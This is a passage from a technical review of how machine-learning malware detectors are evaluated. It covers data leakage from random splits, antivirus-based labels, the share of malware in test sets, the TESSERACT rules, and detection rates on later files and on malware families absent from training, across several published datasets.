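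Saxe and Berlin's detector caught 95.2% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a figure that many advertisements for security products leave out. They divided the files at random into four parts, training on three at a time and testing on the fourth. They also ran the detector on live files for several days and found a similar false positive rate. Customers' computers each ran about five previously unseen programs a day, so the expected number of false alarms on a network of 1,000 computers was about five a day.

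They then explained why the random division was too easy. Most malware files with different checksums, the short codes used to identify exact copies, are automatically generated versions of the same malicious program. A random division puts some versions in the training set and others in the test set, so it can't distinguish recognising slightly modified malware from recognising new malicious toolkits.

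For a harder test, they sorted the files by the compilation date recorded in each one. They discarded files with impossible dates, trained the network on files from before 31 July 2014, and tested it on files from the following year:

| How they divided the files | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.2% | 0.99964 |
| By compilation date | 67.7% | 0.99794 |

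The share of malware that the detector missed rose from 4.8% to 32.3%, yet the ROC AUC barely changed. False positive rates below 0.1% take up one thousandth of the graph's width, so a detector could miss all malware at those rates and lose at most 0.001 of its ROC AUC. This range matters most to a company that can't tolerate many false alarms, but you can learn almost nothing about it from a ROC AUC such as Kolter and Maloof's 0.996.

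Saxe and Berlin report that the detection rate approached 100% when they allowed 1% false positives. The network therefore still had some ability to rank later malware above harmless files, but its scores no longer separated the two well enough at the strict threshold. The looser threshold would produce about 50 false alarms a day on the same 1,000 computers.

The experiment relied on compilation dates, which malware authors can forge, although Saxe and Berlin argue that they have little reason to. Sorting by date may also have left the network with fewer training files than the random division did, which could explain some of the drop in detection. But the later files included new versions of existing toolkits, so the detection rate for completely unknown families may have been lower than 67.7%.

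The abstract and conclusion give only the 95% figure. The abstract also says the system detects "previously unseen malware". That is true in the time-ordered test as well, but someone who reads only the abstract will expect the system to miss one file in twenty instead of one in three.

### Copies, relatives and files from the future

Saxe and Berlin's random and time-ordered results differ because a random division puts near-copies of test files in the training set, which gives the detector help it would not have in use. Comparing checksums removes exact duplicates but misses near-copies, since a malware author can change a file's checksum by changing one byte. Suppose that 80% of the malicious test files are near-copies of training files. If the detector catches 99% of the near-copies and only 60% of the rest, its overall detection rate is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 91%. Reading this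 as the detection rate for unfamiliar malware would overstate that rate by 31 percentage points.

Removing near-copies still leaves more distant relatives in the collection. In tenfold cross-validation, any two members of a family have roughly a one in ten chance of landing in the same group. If a family has only two members, the detector has trained on one when it is tested on the other about 90% of the time. If a family has five, at least one of the other four is in the training set about 99.99% of the time. Cross-validation therefore almost never tests a detector on an unknown family, even if the collection contains thousands of families.

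Large families make the problem worse. Joyce and colleagues found that 12 families accounted for 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets of EMBER2024. A detector can therefore get a good average score by recognising a few families very well.

A random split also lets the detector train on files newer than the ones it is tested on. For example, a gang might release its first program in March and fifty variants by June. If some of the June variants land in the training set and the March program lands in the test set, the detector gets credit for catching it with knowledge that nobody had in March. The labels can also reflect later knowledge, because a researcher assembling the data in December has the corrected label even if antivirus companies didn't recognise the program until May.

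Dates can cause a different problem if the malicious and harmless files come from different periods. Android gains new system functions with each version. If all the malware in a collection predates a certain version, every app in the collection that uses a function introduced with that version is harmless. The detector then learns to tell old apps from new ones, and it scores well on the test set because the test set has the same gap.

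### Labels from antivirus products

All the tests with a published labelling method used antivirus products to label files. Schultz and colleagues used one scanner. Saxe and Berlin used about 55 engines, labelled a file malicious if at least 30% of the engines flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest.

This practice leaves the disputed files out of the test and also mislabels malware that no product recognises. The researchers count such a file as harmless, so when a learned detector correctly flags it, they record a false positive. The test can therefore overstate performance on ordinary malware while penalising the detector for catching what other products miss, which is the ability the vendors advertise.

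Waiting before labelling files reduces the mislabelling. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in the original version of *TESSERACT*, used a cut-off of December 2016 for their Android dataset, more than a year before they assembled it, partly because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts settle after about a year. Joyce and colleagues collected each file's verdicts within 24 hours of its first appearance on VirusTotal and again at least 90 days later. They label a file malicious if at least five products with no known business links to one another flag it in the later scan. The condition about business links matters because some companies license each other's engines or share data, so five detections may all come from one company's verdict.

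Joyce and colleagues also used the two sets of verdicts to build a "challenge" set of 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that later met the standard for malware. This is close to a direct test of whether a learned detector catches malware before antivirus products do, though it can't include malware that the products never recognised. The files come from the whole collection period, so a detector trained on the standard training set may have learned from files newer than the ones it is tested on.

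### The share of malware in the test

Even a detector with an accurate detection rate and false positive rate may disappoint its users if malware is much rarer in use than it was in the test. Let d be the detection rate, f the false positive rate and π the share of files that are malicious. The precision is then

precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Take a detector that catches 95% of malware and flags 1% of harmless files, and give it 100,000 files:

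| Malicious files | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

The detector is the same in every row, but an analyst who investigates an alarm will almost always find malware in the first row and only one time in eleven in the last. Engineers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.1% to raise the precision in the last row to about 50% without losing any detections, which is why companies such as Invincea aim for rates that low.

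The early detectors look less practical by this measure. If one file in a thousand were malicious, the byte-sequence detector of Schultz and colleagues would raise about 6,000 false alarms for every 98 correct ones. Kolter and Maloof's detector would raise about 5,000 if it kept to its target false-alarm rate of 5%. Neither detector was tested on such a mix, since malware made up 77% of Schultz and colleagues' collection and 46% of Kolter and Maloof's.

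The right share of malware in a test set depends on where the detector will run. Pendlebury and colleagues collected estimates for Android that ranged from 6% to 18.8% of apps, and settled on 10%. They also cite research on desktop download events in which most of the programs were malicious, so a balanced test may be reasonable for some purposes. But precision measured with one share of malware can't be assumed to hold with another.

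Saxe and Berlin handled this problem well by using Bayes' theorem to convert the network's score into an estimated probability that the file is malicious, given an assumed share of malware on the customer's network. A score that means a file is probably malware where malware is common can therefore mean a probable false alarm where it is rare. Somebody has to guess the share, but the assumption is at least explicit.

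### The TESSERACT rules

In TESSERACT, Pendlebury and colleagues turned these objections into rules for a fair test. They argue that high published scores make Android malware detection look like a nearly solved problem because the tests are unrealistic. Their software enforces three constraints:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. Within each test period, malicious and harmless files must come from the same dates.
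3. The share of malware in the test must be close to its estimated share in actual use.

Researchers may still change the share of malware in the training set. More malware in training moves the boundary between the classes towards the harmless side, so the detector catches more malware but raises more false alarms. The second rule also applies to the training data, but breaking it there only makes the detector more likely to learn irrelevant differences and does not bias the test.

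Pendlebury and colleagues tried these rules on two well-known detectors. DREBIN, which shares its name with one of the Android collections, separates the classes with a linear boundary over many yes-or-no features. MaMaDroid records which kinds of system function call which others and classifies the pattern with a random forest. They rebuilt DREBIN from its published description, used the original code for MaMaDroid, and checked that they could reproduce the baseline results. They then tested both detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016.

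The table gives F1 scores. In each column, the share of malware is the same in training and in testing:

| How they divided the apps | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
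| Trained on earlier apps, tested on later ones | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The MaMaDroid paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99, from cross-validation on data with 86% malware. The nearest setting in the table gives 0.97, so the reported figure was not a mistake. With 10% malware and a time-ordered test, the same detector scores 0.32.

Each flaw also makes the other's effect look smaller. Correcting only the dates lowers MaMaDroid's F1 from 0.97 to 0.96, which could suggest that time hardly matters. Correcting only the share of malware lowers it to 0.83, but correcting both lowers the original score by two thirds. A high F1 is too easy to get when most apps are malicious. On a test with 90% malware, a program that flagged every app would have a precision of 0.9, a detection rate of 1 and an F1 of 0.95, about the same as both detectors in the time-ordered test. With 10% malware, its F1 would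 be only 0.18.

The second row of the table shows results on apps older than the training data. Pendlebury and colleagues expected detectors to do well on older malware, because the training set would include relatives of many past families. With 10% malware, both detectors scored higher than in the time-ordered test, but well below their cross-validation scores. With 90% malware, they scored slightly lower than in the time-ordered test. Apps from another period are apparently harder to classify, even when that period is earlier.

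#### Area under time

A single average over two years can hide a detector that works for three months and then fails, so Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the score separately for each month. To compare detectors, they also summarise the monthly scores in one number, the *area under time* (AUT). If f(x₁), …, f(x_N) are the values of a measure such as F1 in N successive months, then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

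Each term is the average of the scores for two neighbouring months. Suppose F1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive months. The averages are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the AUT is 0.6. A perfect detector would have an AUT of 1.

A detector with a steady F1 of 0.6 would have the same AUT as the one that fell from 0.9 to 0.3. An operator who plans to retrain every month would prefer the detector that started at 0.9, while an operator who can't retrain would prefer the steady one. AUT is useful for ranking detectors over a fixed period, but it doesn't replace the monthly scores.

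With all three rules in force, the AUT for F1 over 24 months was 0.64 for a neural network that uses DREBIN's features, 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid came last even though it had the best scores in the original papers. The neural network and DREBIN were about level in cross-validation with 10% malware, and DREBIN did better than the neural network in the first few months of the 24-month test.

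These figures come from detectors that nobody updated for two years, which is harsher than normal practice. Chen and colleagues kept F1 high on Android apps by retraining every month with correct labels, so DREBIN's 0.58 is not the score of a well-maintained detector. In the extended version of TESSERACT, however, Kan and colleagues report that detectors may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

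### Windows detectors on later files

Android apps may change faster than Windows programs, so Windows detectors may not decline by the same amount. In *BODMAS*, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues tested four Windows detectors on files that first appeared after the detectors' training data ended. Working with a security company, they collected 57,293 malicious files from August 2019 to September 2020, along with harmless files, and tested the detectors on files from each of the last 12 months of that period.

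Three of the detectors used gradient-boosted trees. One learned from EMBER files from 2017 and 2018, another from the collection of mostly packed programs that Aghakhani and colleagues had assembled, and the third from SOREL-20M, a collection of nearly 20 million files. The fourth was a neural network trained on SOREL-20M. The researchers set each threshold to give 0.1% false positives on held-back files from the detector's own collection. The last column of the table estimates the September detection rate from F1, the false positive rate and the number of files:

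| Detector | F1, own collection | F1, October 2019 | F1, June 2020 | F1, September 2020 | Detection rate, September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, EMBER | 98.6% | 94.9% | 97.8% | 92.1% | 85% |
| Trees, packed programs | 92.1% | 71.1% | 83.2% | 56.0% | 39% |
| Trees, SOREL-20M | 98.8% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 95.7% | 92% |
| Network, SOREL-20M | 98.0% | 94.8% | 96.7% | 82.9% | 71% |

The best detector still caught about nine in ten malicious files more than a year after its training data ended. This is much better than the Android results suggest, but the comparison is rough. Nearly half the files in these tests were malicious, which makes a high F1 easier to get. The decline was also uneven, with all four detectors doing better in June 2020 than in October 2019, so a detector can look stable or obsolete depending on which month is used to test it.

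The type of model and its training data both affected how well a detector handled later files. The two SOREL detectors had scored within a point of each other on their own collection, but by September the neural network missed 29% of malware and the trees missed about 8%. On Android, the neural network had held up better. Neither type is therefore reliably more durable, and a high score on the original collection doesn't predict which detector will stay accurate.

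Harmless software changed too. In February 2020, the false positive rate rose to 4.8% for the SOREL trees and 6.7% for the network, although the researchers had set both thresholds to give a rate of 0.1%. If each computer sees five new programs a day, as Saxe and Berlin estimated, the trees would have raised about 240 false alarms a day on 1,000 computers instead of five. The EMBER detector's rate stayed below 0.1% that month. A test on later malware alone, like Kolter and Maloof's in 2006, would have missed this failure.

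EMBER2024, a newer benchmark, follows some of the rules. Joyce and colleagues use the first 52 weeks of files for training and the next 12 for testing, and they draw malicious and harmless files from the same weeks. They also skip a file if it closely resembles one already chosen from that week. But they don't compare files across weeks, so a file from the first test week can be a near-copy of one from the last training week. Each week has equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, which is convenient for training but means precision on the test set won't match precision in most real networks.

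### Which claims hold up

Some of the claims are false if read as forecasts. MaMaDroid's F1 of 0.99 did not hold on later apps, and the published scores of the three Android detectors ranked them in the wrong order. Schultz and colleagues called cross-validation "a very reliable measure" of accuracy on unseen programs. This is wrong if "unseen" includes malware from a later year, as Saxe and Berlin's two results for the same detector show.

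Other claims are true in a narrower sense than their wording suggests. The detectors of Schultz and colleagues caught many programs that their own signature method missed, but raised more false alarms. Kolter and Maloof caught nearly all of a small set of later malware, but with a threshold too loose for most networks. The 95% in Saxe and Berlin's abstract is a fair estimate for new files from the same mixture of malware, which is useful because so much circulating malware consists of variants. Their own figure of 67.7% is the better estimate for malware from the following year.

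Several of the most attractive claims were not tested. None of the three early projects compared its detector with a commercial product on malware that the product had not yet seen. Saxe and Berlin wrote that machine learning could "potentially" help detect entirely unknown families, but they did not sort their files by family to test this. Schultz and colleagues argued that their byte-sequence detector would be hard to evade because malware authors would have to change so much of a program, but did not report any attempts to evade it.

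## Results on malware families absent from training

Saxe and Berlin sorted their files by date but not by family, so they couldn't measure how well their detector would do on families absent from training. A *held-out-family test* measures this by keeping every identified member of certain families out of the training set and testing the detector on those families. Joyce and colleagues ran one on EMBER2024 and got a much lower score than on the test set as a whole. But malware was far rarer in the new-family test, and that alone could explain most or all of the difference.

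### The last twelve weeks of EMBER2024

EMBER2024 contains 50,500 files from each of 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024. The files are Android apps, Linux programs, PDF documents and three kinds of Windows program, and half of them are malicious. Joyce and colleagues trained boosted trees on the 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks and tested them on the 606,000 from the last 12. Some test files may be near-copies of training files.

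The trees detected 94.48% of the malware in the test set at a false positive rate of 1%, with a PR AUC of 0.9971. Their ROC AUC is 0.9969 in the paper's results table and later discussion, but 0.9949 in one sentence. Joyce and colleagues conclude that the detector resists several weeks of concept drift.

This is good evidence about the ordinary mixture of malware over three months, but it is weak evidence about new families. Seventy-five families have at least ten files in the test set and none in the training set. Together they have 2,709 files, about 0.9% of the malware in the test set. If the detector had missed all of them, its overall detection rate would have dropped by less than one percentage point, so the reported 94.48% is compatible with any detection rate on these families.

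Joyce and colleagues examined these families separately by combining the families' 2,709 files with all 303,000 harmless test files. The PR AUC on this set was 0.8992, and they concluded that performance "clearly degrades" on novel families.

### Rarity and novelty in one score

Malware makes up half of the whole test set but only about 0.9% of the new-family set, which lowers PR AUC by itself. Suppose that the new families were no harder than other malware, so that the detector also caught 94.48% of them at a false positive rate of 1%:

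| Test set | Malicious files | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 303,000 | 286,274 | 3,030 | 99% |
| New families, if no harder | 2,709 | 2,559 | 3,030 | 46% |

Precision falls by more than half with no change in the detector's ability to recognise malware.

A rough calculation suggests that the rarity of malware could explain the drop in PR AUC, even if the new families were no harder to detect than the rest. It assumes that the scores of malicious and harmless files follow two bell curves of equal width. A ROC AUC of 0.9969 then determines how far apart the curves are, which gives the PR AUC for any share of malware. The result is about 0.997 with 50% malware and about 0.90 with 0.9% malware, and both match the reported values.

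Real scores seldom follow bell curves exactly. When malware is this rare, PR AUC also depends heavily on how much malware the detector catches at false positive rates far below 1%, where the curves may fit the scores badly. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out that novelty makes detection worse, but it does mean that the difference between 0.9971 and 0.8992 doesn't show how much worse.

A matched comparison would separate the effect of new families from the effect of having so few malicious files. One could draw 2,709 malicious test files at random from families in the training set, combine them with the same 303,000 harmless files, and calculate the PR AUC. Repeating the draw many times would show how much the result varies by chance. If the new families still scored lower than nearly all the draws, the rarity of malicious files could not be the reason.

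The draws should also have the same mix of file formats as the new families. The detector's ROC AUC was 0.9983 on 64-bit Windows programs but 0.9726 on Android apps, so a group of new families consisting mostly of Android apps would look difficult for that reason alone. Alternatively, researchers could report the detection rate at a fixed threshold or the ROC AUC for the new families, since neither depends on the share of malware. Joyce and colleagues give only the PR AUC for this test.

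Some of the 75 "new" families may be present in the training set as unlabelled files. Joyce and colleagues got the family labels from a program that combines the names antivirus products give to a file, and about 16% of the malicious files in the training and test sets have no family label. The minimum of ten test files per family also excludes the smallest new families, which may be easier or harder to detect than the larger ones.

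### Malware that scanners missed at first

The challenge set provides clearer evidence that some malware is hard for the same detector. It contains 6,315 files that no antivirus product initially flagged. When Joyce and colleagues tested the detector on these files and the usual harmless ones, the PR AUC was 0.5722. Malware made up about 2% of this test, more than twice its share in the new-family test, so the rarity of malware can't explain the much lower score.

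The ROC AUC fell too, from 0.9969 to 0.9542. A randomly chosen harmless file therefore scored above a randomly chosen malicious one about 4.6% of the time, instead of 0.3%. Joyce and colleagues caution that ROC AUC makes a classifier look too good when malware is rare. This makes ROC AUC a poor predictor of an analyst's workload, but it is still a better measure than PR AUC of whether these files are harder to rank. The bell-curve calculation gives a PR AUC of 0.54 for the challenge set, about 0.03 below the reported value. An error of that size could easily hide a moderate effect of novelty in the new-family test.

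However, the challenge set measures evasiveness rather than novelty. A file qualified only if none of about 70 products flagged it at first, and some of those products use machine learning. That selection partly explains a low score for another learned detector. A challenge file may also belong to a family with thousands of training examples and have escaped detection because of an unusual packer.

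Joyce and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each format, and the results show how misleading PR AUC can be when the share of malware varies:

| Format | Challenge files | Share of malware in the test | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .NET (Windows programs) | 805 | 2.6% | 0.9865 | 0.8539 |
| 64-bit Windows programs | 814 | 1.3% | 0.9503 | 0.4651 |
| Android apps | 256 | 1.1% | 0.9101 | 0.2374 |
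| PDF documents | 805 | 11.8% | 0.9066 | 0.7841 |

The paper describes the Android files as particularly difficult because of their low PR AUC. But the Android detector separated malicious from harmless files slightly better than the PDF detector did, as measured by ROC AUC. The PDF detector's PR AUC was over three times as high, at least partly because malware was eleven times as common in its test set.

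### New and known families in the same month

Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with BODMAS, a dataset of 581 malware families with labels curated by a security company's analysts. They trained boosted trees on all files dated before October 2019, which included about one month of malware, and set the threshold to give a false positive rate of at most 0.1% on held-back files. They then recorded how much malware the detector missed in each of the next 12 months, separating families that were in the training data from those that were not.

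The detector, threshold and month are the same for both groups, and the share of malware missed doesn't depend on how many files a group contains. The table gives five of the months. Its last two columns are estimates calculated from the published miss rates:

| Month | Missed, known families | Missed, new families | New families' share of malware | New families' share of missed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
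| October 2019 | 3.4% | 43.0% | 3% | 31% |
| January 2020 | 2.2% | 27.0% | 3% | 30% |
| April 2020 | 2.5% | 8.1% | 5% | 15% |
| July 2020 | 5.2% | 6.8% | 20% | 25% |
| September 2020 | 5.8% | 16.4% | 14% | 31% |

In all 12 months, the detector missed a larger share of the new families than of the known ones. The ratio between the two miss rates varied widely, even with one detector and one collection. It was nearly 13 in October but only 1.3 in July.

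New families still accounted for only about 15% to 35% of the missed files in any month, because most malware belonged to known families. Better detection of variants of known families may therefore do more to reduce the total number of missed files. The new-family column is more relevant to an operator worried about a new kind of attack.

The miss rate on new families tended to fall over the year, although nobody updated the detector. Yang and colleagues do not explain the change. The later families may have resembled known malware more closely, or a few large, easily detected families may have dominated the later months.

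The experiment also defined "new" loosely, counting any family absent from the September 2019 sample, including older families that happened not to appear that month. A full year of training data would have included more of these families. The harmless files date back to 2007, so the detector may have partly learned to tell old files from recent ones. The high miss rate in October is strong evidence that new families can be much harder to detect, but it isn't a good estimate of the miss rate for a commercial product trained on millions of files.

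### Families with close relatives

Leaving a malware family out of training may reduce its detection only slightly if the training set contains close relatives of that family. In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested how well detection transfers between families. They trained a separate MalConv network, which reads raw bytes, on each of 184 common Windows families, using 10,000 files per family together with harmless files. They then measured the share of every other family that each network detected.

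They used the results to build tests in which ten families appear only in training and ten others only in testing. In the "easy" tests, a network trained on any one of the training families caught roughly 90% of each test family. The targets were 50% for the "medium" tests and 25% for the "hard" ones. They made ten tests at each level and tried four detectors, including XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, on EMBER features:

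| Detector | Ordinary test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, EMBER features | 99.6% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| Short byte sequences | 94.9% | 79.5% | 66.1% | 58.5% |
| MalConvGCT, an extended version of MalConv | 93.3% | 83.4% | 61.5% | 33.5% |
| MalConv | 91.1% | 85.9% | 63.8% | 44.7% |

Patel and colleagues call these figures accuracies, but some or all of them may be detection rates, because an accuracy of 33.5% would be worse than random guessing on a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. They don't give false positive rates with these figures.

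With no files from the test families in its training data, XGBoost scored only about half a point below its ordinary result in the easy tests, but nearly 27 points below it in the hard tests. Patel and colleagues chose the families using MalConv, not XGBoost, so the drop can't come simply from picking files on which XGBoost had failed. Training on a given family helped both types of model with nearly the same other families.

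The researchers looked for families that transfer poorly, because they wanted tests difficult enough for a small academic dataset to reveal differences between good detectors. The hard result therefore does not estimate performance on a typical new family. Training on only ten families is also unrealistic, since a commercial training set would probably include some relatives of most test families.

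Patel and colleagues also trained MalConv on the ten families that transferred worst. The network caught nearly every file from those ten and almost nothing from the others. They say these families are so distinctive that the network could learn each one individually and treat everything else as harmless. When they trained it on the families that transferred best, average detection across all 184 families ranged from 71% to 81%, and adding more of these families did not reliably improve it.

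A high average detection rate can hide failures on new families that have no useful relatives in the training data. *VOLTRON* (2025) reports that its Android detector caught 95.20% of malware from new families at a false positive rate of 2.72%, but caught nothing from 7 of the 54 test families. If one of those seven became common, the average would drop even if the detector and the families stayed the same. MaMaDroid, the comparison detector in *VOLTRON*, caught 89.11% at a false positive rate of 2.5%, so most of the success on new families did not depend on the newer method.

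Having close relatives of a new malware family in the training set helps a detector label the family correctly, but makes it harder to notice that the family is new. *FARM* (2026) describes a system that sorts malware into families and flags files that seem to belong to none of them. The system flagged 84% of the files from families left out of training, but only 20% of those from the vobfus family. Vobfus often installs two other kinds of malware, fareit and zbot, which were both in the training set. Vobfus formed a distinct group only when the researchers removed both.

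Failing to recognise that a family is new matters more for a system that names families than for one that only labels files malicious or harmless. Yang and colleagues trained a family classifier on ten BODMAS families and counted an answer as correct if the true family was among its top two predictions. Accuracy was above 98% on files from those ten families but about 20% to 60% on all malware, because the classifier had no correct name for most new files.

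### Five files from a new family

Security companies often obtain a few files from a new family before it spreads. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, simulated this situation with MalConv and the 57 BODMAS families that have at least 100 files. For each family, he reserved the ten most recent files for testing and put the five files immediately before them in the training set. He removed the family's older files but kept the files of the other families. The training sets contained about 44,500 malicious files on average.

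MalConv detected all ten test files for 34 of the 57 families. It missed at least one file from each of the other 23 and did worst on Vflooder, detecting only one of the ten files. In total it missed 60 of 570 files, or 10.5%, with a false positive rate below 1%.

This experiment tests a family that is scarce in the training data, not absent from it. The family's five training files date from just before the test files, so some may be near-copies of test files. Without a second run that leaves out those five, nobody can tell how much they helped the network recognise the family, or whether training on the other 56 families would have been enough.

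A classifier may not recognise later members of a malware family even if its training set included that family. Yang and colleagues' family classifier had 52 training files from a family called sfone. In May and June, 2,491 more arrived, possibly including new variants, and the classifier's accuracy on known families dropped.

Each family also had only ten test files. A detector that catches 74% of a family's files would still catch all ten about one time in twenty. Some of the 34 perfect results probably come from families whose files the detector would miss fairly often in a larger test.

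Rullo also took the malicious and harmless files from different collections. The harmless ones came from Windows installations, so MalConv may partly have learned to recognise ordinary Windows software, the shortcut that Raff and colleagues warned about. The training files from other families could also be newer than the test files, in which case the detector was trained on data that didn't exist when the test files appeared.

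*Phantomware* mainly aims to improve detection by adding artificial examples. Rullo shifts the network's internal representations of harmless files toward the target family, labels the results malicious, and retrains the final layer. Detection rose from 510 to 558 of the 570 test files, but the false positive rate rose from below 1% to between 1% and 8%. Lowering the original detector's threshold would also have caught more malware and produced more false positives, so measuring how much the artificial examples themselves help would require comparing the detectors at the same false positive rate.

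### Familiar malware that disappears

A detector's detection rate can fall even when no new malware appears. Suppose a detector catches all of 60 easy files and 28 of 40 hard ones, a detection rate of 88%. If criminals retire an old family and 20 of the easy files disappear, the detector catches 68 of the remaining 80, or 85%, although the hard files have not changed.

Harang and Ducau (2018), in *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, argue that most drift is of this kind. At the security company Sophos, they collected three million Windows files for each month from January 2017 to April 2018, about 70% of them harmless. They trained one network per month and applied each network to the files from all later months.

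The network's output layer was used to measure how similar each file was to the training examples. It has w competing outputs for each class instead of one, and training pushes each output for the correct class towards 1/w. The score for a class is wʷ times the product of its outputs, which reaches 1 only if they all equal 1/w. With two outputs per class, values of 0.5 and 0.5 give 4 × 0.25 = 1, but values of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.36. The outputs tend to be similar near the training examples and to differ elsewhere. A file near the boundary between malicious and harmless also gets a low score, so a low score doesn't always mean that a file is unlike the training examples.

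On average, the share of files with a confidence of at least 0.9 fell by about 4 percentage points per quarter, while the share with a confidence of at most 0.1 rose by only about 1 point. Harang and Ducau interpret the fall as familiar malware disappearing and the rise as new malware arriving, so they conclude that innovation is slow.

These shares must add up to 100%, so the share of files in between rose by about 3 points per quarter. Some of these files may be partly new, for example old malware with a new packer. The trend also covers harmless files, which made up most of the collection, so it doesn't measure changes in malware alone. The study supports the claim that completely unfamiliar files arrive slowly, but not the stronger claim that old families disappear and little else changes.

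Harang and Ducau also followed two families that were absent from their January 2017 data. One was WannaCry, ransomware that spread widely that year. The January network made high-confidence predictions for 55.9% of later WannaCry files and detected over 99.9% of those. Harang and Ducau suggest that it generalised well to WannaCry because it had learned from earlier ransomware. The other family, HWorld, existed before 2017. The network made high-confidence predictions for only 2.75% of HWorld files and detected 94.3% of those.

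These detection rates cover only the files that the network classified with high confidence. For HWorld, that is about 3,800 of 138,429 files, and Harang and Ducau give no detection rate for the rest. The network classified much of the other new family with high confidence but almost none of HWorld, though it may have detected more HWorld files with lower confidence.

Another test measured how far the nine most common named families moved from their January positions in the feature space. Only the worm Ramnit-A showed a possible steady drift. But the test included only families present in every month, which excludes new families and any that died out. Scanner names may also make families look stable, because a variant that changes enough may get a different or generic name. The result is still useful evidence that popular families can persist for over a year with little change in their static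 features.

### Two families behind an Android decline

Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, asked which families caused a detector's decline. Using Android apps from 2014 to 2018, they trained a linear classifier with DREBIN's features on the first six months of apps. For each later month, they trained a second classifier on the original training set plus half of that month's apps, then tested both classifiers on the other half. If only the second classifier caught a piece of malware, detecting it must have required information from that month.

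Most of the difference came from two families. Dnotua was absent from the first six months and became common around month 31. Airpush was present from the start but changed. When Chow and colleagues added six months of Dnotua apps to the original training set, detection improved greatly over the whole period, although some drops remained. Adding harmless apps from the test month made little difference, so changes in harmless apps were not an important cause here.

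They also trained a classifier on each of the five largest families separately, using files from the six months after the family first appeared. The table shows the share of later files it caught:

| Trained on | Dowgin | Dnotua | Kuguo | Airpush | Revmob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowgin | 84.0% | 1.1% | 93.7% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Dnotua | 54.1% | 98.7% | 41.1% | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| Kuguo | 61.2% | 1.2% | 36.8% | 19.0% | 7.1% |
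| Airpush | 2.9% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 51.4% | 3.0% |
| Revmob | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.3% | 100.0% |

A family name is a poor guide to which training files will help detect that family. No other family was useful as training data for detecting Dnotua, but a classifier trained on Dnotua's early files caught nearly all its later ones. A classifier trained on early Airpush files caught only about half of the later ones. Training on Dowgin caught 93.7% of Kuguo files, while training on early Kuguo files caught only 36.8%.

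The original classifier missed Dnotua even though it already recorded the two most important features for detecting it, a web address belonging to Google's tag manager and a function that starts a background service. Both also appear in harmless apps, and the classifier gave them little weight. About 88% of Dnotua apps used the function, compared with 6% of harmless ones, so labelled examples of Dnotua were enough to make the function useful for detection. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that retraining on a fixed set of features can reverse most of the decline.

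Dnotua's arrival is strong evidence that a single new family can greatly lower a detector's average score. Harang and Ducau's networks would probably have registered such a family as a sudden rise in unfamiliar files, which an average over many months can hide. But Airpush was just as clearly a known family, so the decline doesn't show that novelty is the only cause, or even the main one.

Chow and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to the five largest of 177 families, so any explanation they found had to involve large families. They acknowledge that this ignores trends among the smaller families.

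## Detectors moved to data from another source

In the tests on new malware families, the training and test files mostly came from the same collections. A deployed detector receives files that the researchers did not collect. If the malicious and harmless training files came from different places, any trace of a file's origin also predicts its label, and the detector may learn to recognise the collection instead of the malware.

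### A perfect score from an irrelevant marker

Suppose a team gets 1,000 malicious programs from a malware archive and 1,000 harmless ones from a fresh Windows installation. The archive's software leaves a marker in every file it stores, and the Windows files don't have it. A real sign of malice, such as code that disables antivirus software, occurs in 80% of the malicious programs and 10% of the harmless ones. A detector that used only this sign would be right 85% of the time. One that used only the marker would be right every time, including on held-back files from the same two collections.

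Training therefore favours the marker. Suppose that it produces this detector, which flags a file when F is above zero:

F = 10c + 2m − 6

Malicious training files have an F of 4 or 6, and harmless ones have an F of −6 or −4. If a logistic function converts F to a probability, the correct class gets at least 98% in every case, so the loss is already small and training has little reason to give m more weight. The results on new files depend on where the marker occurs:

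| Files with the marker | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy, equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious files, no harmless ones | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A random half of each class | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All harmless files, no malicious ones | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The second row describes a company whose programs never passed through the archive. The detector labels all of them harmless, even though it learned something about m. An operator with labelled files from that company could move the threshold from 0 to −5 and get back to 85% accuracy. Tests that reset the threshold on the new data can therefore give better results than a customer would get.

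A file's age can act as such a marker. In BODMAS, for example, the harmless files go back years further than the malware. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) analyses BODMAS using only harmless files from the same period as the malware, which removes the age clue but not other traces of how the two groups were collected.

### Windows detectors on other datasets

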